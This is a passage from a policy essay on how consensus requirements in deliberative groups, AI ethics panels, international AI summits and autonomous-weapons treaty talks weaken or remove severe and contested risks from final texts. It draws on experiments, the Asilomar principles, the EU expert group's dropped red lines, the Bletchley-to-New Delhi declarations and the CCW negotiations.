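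A demand for agreement can also protect a minority. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of five discussed how a society should distribute income. The experiment varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Overall, women spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women under majority rule.

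The likely reason is that a majority can ignore people whose votes it doesn't need, but has to find out what the quiet members think when it needs every vote. This is an argument for consensus on a panel where, say, two specialists in biological weapons sit among eighteen software engineers. But the study measured who spoke and who had influence, not whether groups found a correct answer, and a concern that is heard may still not reach the final text. The results also don't support using consensus in every group, since women who were in the majority did better under majority rule.

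Both this study and the deliberative polls suggest separating the requirement that every member be heard from the requirement that every member accept the same conclusion. Consensus panels usually combine the two.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, propose *meta-consensus*, a goal that fits this separation. Members who reach it still disagree about the answer but agree on which values are legitimate, which disputed beliefs are credible, or which options deserve consideration.

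A panel might be split, with half its members putting the chance of losing control of an AI system within ten years below 1% and the other half putting it above 10%. If the panel needs a single finding, it may settle on a phrase such as "the likelihood is uncertain" or drop the subject. With a meta-consensus, it could publish both ranges, say that informed people can reasonably hold either, and list the evidence that would move each side. A government reading this would learn that half the panel sees a substantial risk, which it could not learn from the vague phrase.

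Meta-consensus still requires members to agree on which views are credible, so a lone member with an unusual but correct worry can lose at that stage. Members might instead accept too much, if a company insists that its convenient doubts are legitimate and gets them published beside much better-supported claims. Meta-consensus also suits findings better than commitments. A rule on safety testing has to set a number of weeks, and a developer can't know when it may release a model if members agree only that two weeks and ten weeks are both credible positions.

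### Machine mediators

Large language models can now draft a group's statement for it. The best-known system is the *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question without talking to one another. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members then critique the winning statement, and the system uses their critiques to write new drafts and repeats the ranking.

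The trials involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterwards. The researchers compared the texts of opinions and statements, and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

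This is encouraging for minority views. Everyone writes before seeing what the others think, so nobody stays silent because the group seems to have decided, and the critiques give objectors a second chance. But the system chooses the statement it expects members to like best, without checking facts. If a warning is correct and most members dislike it, a draft that softens it may win. A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead, and it measures which statements people liked, not which were right.

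Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile with a best answer. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o joined the chat as a facilitator. It had none of the facts about the cities, but it kept track of pros and cons and called on quiet members. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. Groups with the AI facilitator also shared about three more of the 30 facts.

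Their decisions did not improve. The best city was chosen by 31% of the groups without help and 23% of those with the AI facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding up the good and bad facts that members had mentioned would have led 63% of the AI-assisted groups to the best city, but most of those groups chose another one. Newer models might facilitate better than GPT-4o, but the problem here was how people weighed the facts once they had them, which asking quiet members to speak doesn't fix.

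### What the public has agreed about AI

Members of the public have deliberated about AI itself in a few organised exercises. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans, and chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users are told.

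The same year, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants agreed on most proposals but remained divided on whether an AI should prioritise the common good or individual liberty. The organisers then trained a model on the rules that had support across groups with different opinions, and left out the divisive ones. This was a sensible way to write rules for one chatbot, and also a clear example of an inclusion threshold removing contested items. Unusually, the organisers published the rules they left out.

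Both exercises were about how chatbots should behave. They provide little evidence of how the public would judge a small chance of a catastrophe, a question on which participants would have to rely on experts who disagree.

### From volunteers to experts and negotiators

Most of these experiments used students or paid volunteers rather than experts, but low motivation is probably not the main problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option even when they had a financial incentive to find the better one. Professional training doesn't remove the bias toward shared information either. Larson, Christensen, Abbott and Franz (1996) gave teams of two doctors and a medical student partly different information about the same patients, and the teams still discussed the shared information more readily.

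Real panels have some advantages over the student groups in the experiments. The students had to work from memory in a single sitting, while a panel may have months, written drafts and outside reviewers. Panel members also usually know one another's specialities, which helped groups in the experiments. A fact that only two members know is therefore more likely to come up than it was in the laboratory. But panel members may be at least as prone as the students to judge new facts by their existing preferences, since experts have often defended their positions in print. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the idea that groups are less likely to overlook unshared facts when they believe a task has a demonstrably correct answer. Experts on AI risk lack such an answer, because nobody can demonstrate the probability of an event that has never happened.

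Laboratory findings apply less well to negotiators. The standard hidden-profile experiment assumes that everyone wants the best option and will share relevant facts if they think of them. A diplomat or a company's representative may withhold a fact on purpose, and changing the order of discussion will not bring it out. The encouraging results from deliberative polls also transfer poorly. A voter in Dallas could change their mind over a weekend and record it privately, but a delegate has instructions from a government or an employer and must answer for the text in public. The results for lay groups are therefore a reasonable guide to scientific panels whose members speak for themselves, but a poor guide to summits.

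## How drafters settle objections: AI principles from 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, companies, governments and research groups published dozens of statements of principle on how people should build and use AI. The groups that drafted them often mixed academics who spoke for themselves with employees of companies and lobby organisations. Almost none of the statements were binding, so members gave up little by accepting one. Surviving drafts and insiders' accounts show fairly clearly how drafters handled objections.

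### A 90% threshold at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, invited AI researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the Asilomar conference centre in California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the participants arrived at 23 principles. Before the meeting, the organisers compiled a long list of views on managing AI, merged those that overlapped, then surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes wrote several versions of one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version, and at least 90% of participants supported each principle on the final list.

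This rule is much easier to meet than unanimity, because a few objectors cannot block a principle. But a principle with 85 supporters out of 100 still fails. The institute's account does not list the statements that fell short, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the threshold removed.

Several severe and contested risks stayed in the final text. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues". One calls for planning and mitigation against "catastrophic or existential risks". Another requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that could rapidly increase in quality or number by improving or copying themselves. A third would allow developers to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity.

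The wording made these principles easy to accept. Efforts against catastrophic risks need only be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a signatory who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can sign and do nothing. The principles state only that advanced AI "could" represent a profound change in the history of life. The principle on autonomous weapons calls on countries to avoid an arms race but leaves open whether they should ban the weapons. Gizmodo reported at the time that discussions were often contentious and that developers could violate the principles without consequences.

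The choice of participants probably also helped the long-term principles pass. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the invitation-only format and argue that the institute used the meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. The organisers cared about extreme risks and wrote the first list. Sceptical participants could have applied the same 90% rule and cut all five long-term principles.

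The institute's later campaigning used much stronger language. In 2025 it published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An open letter needs no threshold of agreement, because people who disagree don't sign. AI had also advanced a great deal in those eight years, so the different procedure only partly explains the stronger language.

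### Agreeing for opposite reasons

One Asilomar principle, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts have no consensus on those limits. The Future of Life Institute published comments on it from two signatories. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he worried that it hinted at an immediate danger and would distract people from problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville agreed because, in his view, safety researchers should assume the worst case, in which AI becomes as capable as possible.

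The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two judges may both rule that the state cannot punish someone for a speech, one because free speech helps democracy and the other because it respects the speaker's autonomy. People can also agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it requires, as when the drafters of a constitution guarantee equality without settling which practices violate it.

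Such agreements let people act together without first resolving disputes that may never end. They also show the losing side some respect, since a judge who is outvoted in one case does not have to give up a whole theory of law, and they leave room for people to change their minds later. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI, arguing that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term risks could support many of the same policies without settling which problem matters more. Weld and Yampolskiy, for example, might both want better tests of what AI systems can do.

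Agreeing on an abstract word, rather than on a specific action that people can carry out, can leave the whole dispute for later. One Asilomar principle says that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, an Asilomar participant, told Gizmodo that "we hope people will interpret it in many ways". Another participant, the philosopher Patrick Lin, recalled much talk of aligning AI with human values and little discussion of what those values are. If regulators had to decide whether a particular self-improving system needed "strict" controls, the signatories would have to start the argument they had avoided in 2017.

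### The EU's red lines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI tried to be more specific. Its 52 members worked on its ethics guidelines for about nine months. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 from industry if lobbying associations are included. They count only four experts in ethics. The members also included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to humanity's survival.

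Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out work on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

The term "red lines" disappeared early. According to the law firm Freshfields, a leaked draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", with a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018), the High-Level Expert Group on AI called the section "Critical concerns raised by AI", admitted that members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were, and asked the public for help on this point. The European Commission's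 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments on the draft. Klöver and Fanta found neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" in the final text of April 2019.

The table compares the public draft with the final guidelines and with the EU AI Act, the law that followed in 2024.

| Subject | Public draft, 2018 | Final guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Governments should "never" score citizens systematically; a later section asks for transparency and an opt-out | Scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
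| Facial identification | Strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it | The law should define whether, when and how people may use it | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that passes for human | People must always know | People should always know | Requires disclosure in most cases |
| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Same | Does not cover military AI |
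| Advanced AI | Names examples in the main text and proposes investment to reduce uncertainty | Calls for regular assessment and puts the examples in a footnote | Sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models |

The final text weakened some of these items much more than others. On scoring, the drafters kept the cautious version and dropped the "never". On weapons and disguised AI, the substance hardly changed. Metzinger slightly overstated the change when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The final guidelines state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody should use a system in a given form if it allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. But they don't name any use of AI that always fails this test, as the red lines were meant to do.

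Metzinger blamed the group's industry representatives for the change. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In her public statement in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the group's diversity and its hard work to find consensus, argued that companies and governments need "concrete and pragmatic guidance", and did not mention red lines.

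Critics of red lines could reasonably argue that a badly written ban could prohibit legitimate uses. The public draft mentions that automatic identification can help detect fraud and terrorist financing, and that schools already score people in a limited way. But careful definitions can solve much of that problem, and companies that sell identification systems had money at stake. The objection was therefore probably at least partly about cost, though the public accounts of what happened inside the group come mainly from members who were disappointed with the result.

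A majority vote might not have saved the red lines either. If all 26 members from industry had voted against them, the other 26 could only have tied. The industry members might not all have voted the same way, since Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the proposal, but the group's composition may have mattered as much as its need for consensus.

### The dispute over long-term risks

The public draft also had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which it described as highly controversial within the group. It gave three examples: AI systems with conscious experience, AI systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that each generation of self-improving AI might build a more powerful successor, and that human values might be lost along the way even if the original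 designers had built them in carefully.

The draft called these concerns speculative and said that their probability might be very low, but that the harm could in some cases be very high. It therefore recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

Some members thought even this went too far. Klöver and Fanta report that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither of them and relies on other people's account of the threat. Floridi had already argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible.

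This kind of objection is about plausibility. Dignum and Floridi were academics, and the section would not have kept any company's product off the market, since no company had a self-improving general AI. They may also have feared that speculation would discredit the rest of the document, as Weld had feared it would distract people from nearer problems. The threat works the same way whatever the motive, because a group that wants well-known experts to endorse its text gives each of them something close to a veto.

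The final guidelines keep a short passage on long-term concerns under the same heading as before. It says that the possible impact and the uncertainty call for regular assessments. Klöver and Fanta therefore overstate the loss when they write that the section disappeared completely apart from a hint in a footnote. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The final text omits the proposal to invest in research and the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values, so readers no longer learn why anyone holds these concerns.

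The Swedish mathematician Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment. In an opinion piece extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

### From guidelines to bans

In its policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, the group called on lawmakers to ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI. The same experts thus agreed on something very like the red line they had left out of their guidelines two months earlier. One possible reason is that a company could consistently oppose a voluntary ban and accept a legal one, since a law applies to every competitor, while a voluntary guideline disadvantages only the companies that follow it.

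In February 2020 the Commission published its next major document, a White Paper on AI that set out a plan for future legislation. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a fellow member of the expert group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group. The paper left out autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution seeking talks on a treaty to ban them. It omitted this severe risk even though no panel of 52 people had to agree on the text.

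The AI Act went further than the guidelines. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Two of the four practices that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out, citizen scoring and facial identification, are now at least partly illegal. The Act also returned to long-term risks. Its preamble says that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should consider problems of human control and models that copy themselves.

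This sequence fits the idea that costly and contested items drop out when people seek agreement and can return when they vote, but it isn't strong evidence because too much else changed. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition tool, and the Act now bans untargeted collection of that kind. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and made general-purpose AI much harder to dismiss as a distant prospect. Elected politicians and governments had also taken over the decisions from a panel that was half industry.

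The voting rule's effect is hard to isolate, even in the final negotiations. EU governments could have passed the Act by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, but in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed it. Reluctant governments may have compromised because they expected to lose a vote, or they may have been satisfied with the text.

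The consensus guidelines also contributed to the law. The European Commission says they introduced the seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety and transparency, that guided its later legislative work. A weak text that everyone accepts can thus help produce a stronger one, although Metzinger suspected that industry used the ethics debate to delay regulation. The timing gives some support to both views, since the group paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, and the bans took effect in February 2025.

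### Which themes recur

Three surveys compared large numbers of these documents. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched the web, found 84 guidelines and coded the principles in each by hand. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, preventing harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability appeared in 14, human dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

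Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Every document mentioned fairness and non-discrimination, and nearly all mentioned privacy and accountability. About a third said developers should consider long-term effects, which include much more than catastrophes.

These counts show which words recur, not whether the drafters agreed on what to do. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered and who should act on them. "Fairness" might mean equal error rates for different ethnic groups in one document and a fair share of AI's profits in another. Sunstein's idea describes this situation well.

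The documents also draw on one another. The EU group took its ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by Floridi that had merged the principles in six earlier documents, including Asilomar's. The project's paper listed "capability caution" under the principle of doing no harm. The EU draft's passage on doing no harm covers privacy, discrimination, vulnerable people and the environment but omits capability caution. When each new group builds on what earlier groups had in common, popular themes gain more support each round, and a theme that one group drops may not come back.

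Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and looked for gaps as well as overlaps. Accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them. Hagendorff observed that engineers can offer technical fixes for problems in these areas, so a company can address them without changing its business. The guidelines seldom discussed the political abuse of AI, or the hidden energy use and poorly paid data labelling behind it. One would expect roughly this pattern if drafters tend to drop items that would be burdensome to adopt.

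Artificial general intelligence was largely missing too. Hagendorff thought this could be justified because the technology was speculative, but noted that a significant part of the AI community took its dangers seriously. One suggested explanation was that most guidelines were written by people with a background in computer science and its applications, not by philosophers or others used to speculative questions. The omission may have had nothing to do with seeking consensus. About a fifth of the documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues came from private companies, which had no need to reach agreement with outsiders. Since the surveys covered finished texts, they cannot show whether an earlier draft included a missing risk.

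### Principles that governments adopted

Governments began to adopt principles of their own in May 2019, when 42 countries backed a recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Under these principles, AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable" safety risk, but each government can decide what that means. The recommendation does not list any forbidden uses. It was still influential, because the G20 group of large economies, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles based on it a month later.

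Broad agreement does not always remove firm prohibitions. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is blunter than anything in the EU guidelines, and the members included governments that critics accuse of mass surveillance.

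The recommendation is not legally binding, so a government could accept the sentence without changing its practices. The AI Act's ban on social scoring is narrower and has many conditions, but a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

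## How states narrow the agenda: AI summits and treaties

In November 2023 the UK government hosted other governments and leading AI companies at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. South Korea, France and India held further summits in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The declarations from these meetings, like UNESCO's recommendation, are not legally binding, yet the later ones contain much less about severe risks.

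### Four declarations

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) listed abilities that could make a model a severe risk, such as helping non-state groups build chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, or copying itself without human permission. The statements from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi are mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and economic development.

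| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Stayed out | No leading AI power | China | United States and UK | No leading AI power |
| Catastrophic harm | Possible, whether deliberate or not | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
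| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | None | Plan to develop proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Main promise on safety (none binding) | Cooperate on research and risk-based policies | Share testing methods and work on thresholds | Keep addressing risks to reliable information | None; recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" |

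The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk", even though people at the summit were still interested in both. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said that participants discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever".

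### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

A risk threshold is a point at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop, for example when a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify such thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government presented this as a first. However, the ministers did not commit to adopting thresholds or say what should happen to a model that crossed one.

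The Paris statement contains no proposals and does not mention the plan. Its signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul without describing them, and the New Delhi declaration omits even that reference. Officials may have continued the work elsewhere, but neither document records a result.

Companies took up the idea separately in Seoul, where 16 AI developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025.

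That is more than the governments managed, probably because the companies did not have to agree with one another on where to set the limits. But this also lets each company set its own thresholds and change them. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to define their own risk levels.

Nolan describes two new promises that companies made in New Delhi: to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in languages that developers have neglected. Both could be useful, but neither would make a company delay a dangerous model.

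### Why the later texts changed

The need for consensus explains the summits poorly, because a state that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it and the others can still issue it. China attended the ministerial meetings in Seoul but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex (2024). Business Standard reported that the United States and the UK refused to sign in Paris. China's absence may have made the Seoul text easier to agree on, but the Paris text stayed weak even without the United States and the UK, and the UK complained that it did not deal sufficiently with national security. The drafters might have softened the Paris text earlier in the hope of keeping the United States, though the surviving draft doesn't show this.

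The hosts' aims explain more about the summits' agendas. As co-chairs of the Paris summit, France and India put public-interest AI, jobs and energy on its agenda. India then organised its own summit around seven themes, most of them about development.

The drafts fit this explanation. Three days before the Paris summit, the Council of the EU circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which already had the final wording on safety and no thresholds. The main late change replaced a sentence about mapping AI governance with a vaguer one. The New Delhi draft in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) dates from nine days before the final text and is almost identical to it. If anyone proposed thresholds, the proposal had failed by then. The New Delhi draft is labeled "revised", and an earlier version may have contained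 more.

The Trump administration probably came too late to shape most of the work behind the Paris summit, though it may explain the American refusal to sign. Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the summit. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, along with companies and other organisations, that had spent seven months looking for points of consensus. The new administration could have had more influence on the New Delhi text. According to Nolan, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios used that summit to reject centralised oversight of AI.

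Wider participation also changed what the typical signatory wanted. Many of the newer signatories have no frontier AI developers and worry more about being left behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations the UN held before a meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Perhaps nobody vetoed severe risks in New Delhi, and most governments cared more about other things.

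Four declarations are too few to separate these explanations cleanly, because the hosts, governments and guest lists all changed at around the same time. But a diverse group can evidently agree on strong language, since the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. Accepting it meant endorsing a finding, which required little of them. China did not join when ministers moved on to thresholds, which might one day restrict its companies, although it may have had other reasons.

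### What smaller groups agreed

The summits' more practical results came mostly from smaller groups. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten AI companies to discuss testing new models, according to the British government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same governments signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of government AI safety institutes that first met in November 2024. These governments already had similar aims, and they could cooperate on tests without agreeing on when to stop a model.

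Besides the *International AI Safety Report*, the summits produced the Seoul ministers' list of dangerous abilities, which gave officials in different countries some common terms for what to test. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants thought international bodies were converging on a similar set of risks, partly because of the safety report and a later one by a UN scientific panel. The participants spoke anonymously and were already involved in AI policy, so this is only modest evidence of wider agreement.

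### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states sat with companies, researchers and civil society. The meeting produced no new rules. Its mandate was to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Participants debated AI's opportunities and effects, unequal access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The co-chairs summarise such a session, so delegations don't have to negotiate a declaration line by line.

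This format made it easier to raise severe risks. The UN panel presented its report, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio had already warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (UN News, *'The science is here'*). IISD reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named "red lines" among four priorities. Delegations could not strike these warnings from the record, but they did not have to act on them. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet given it a mandate beyond that meeting.

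### A treaty with optional duties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, negotiated a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations as non-members, without a vote. They still had influence because the members wanted them to join the treaty.

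Negotiators found private companies the hardest subject to agree on. According to press reports from early 2024, the United States and several other countries wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose, and it must declare which it has chosen. Since private companies build nearly all frontier AI, much of the treaty's effect on it depends on this choice.

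The negotiators handled security mainly by limiting the convention's scope. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous model that a company is still developing could therefore fall outside the convention. The negotiators kept only a weak provision on bans, which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights.

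The United States, the UK and the EU all signed on the first day, although a signature does not bind a state until it ratifies the treaty. The exemptions may have been worth accepting to get the United States to sign. A stricter treaty without it would have covered companies in Europe, which the AI Act already regulates, but not the American government. However, a government that wants to do little about private developers can now join the treaty and keep much of its freedom.

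### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

Consensus had a much clearer effect on the talks about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add rules for particular weapons through binding agreements called protocols. They decide by consensus, so one persistent objection can stop a proposal. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

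The objectors first weakened the text's substance. In September 2026, a group of government experts met in Geneva to finish a text on autonomous weapons. On the last day, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that one of these safeguards required humans to review targets selected by AI. A report by China's state news agency, Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably. Citing the same investigation, it also says that each country brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed session and made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow.

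Tan also notes that the US defence department's own 2023 directive contains similar safeguards. The American objection was therefore probably not that they were unworkable. President Trump had ordered an update of that directive in June 2026.

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly to get around the veto. Its resolutions cannot force the CCW to act, but they show how much support a proposal has and can start a separate process. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstained. The United States had voted for a milder resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, under President Biden, so the change of government probably affected its position.

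The CCW's review conference met three weeks after the vote. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate for further talks then changed:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
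| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters made most of these concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree, roughly as Underdal's law predicts when a group needs its least enthusiastic members. Russia reportedly would not accept the word "negotiate", although 163 countries had voted for "negotiations" in October. The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly has more members than the CCW and voting for a recommendation commits states to little. But the two bodies considered nearly the same request within a month, so the consensus rule explains the outcome much more convincingly here than at the AI summits.

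JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia thinks existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the United States prefers voluntary norms. States could have tested these arguments against new binding rules in negotiations, but because the objectors refused to negotiate, they did not have to persuade anyone.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide later whether it should be binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the United States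 or Russia can still block the text or its adoption as a protocol.

Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could take a text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013, or negotiate one among themselves. Either route would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

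## How delay works in standards bodies

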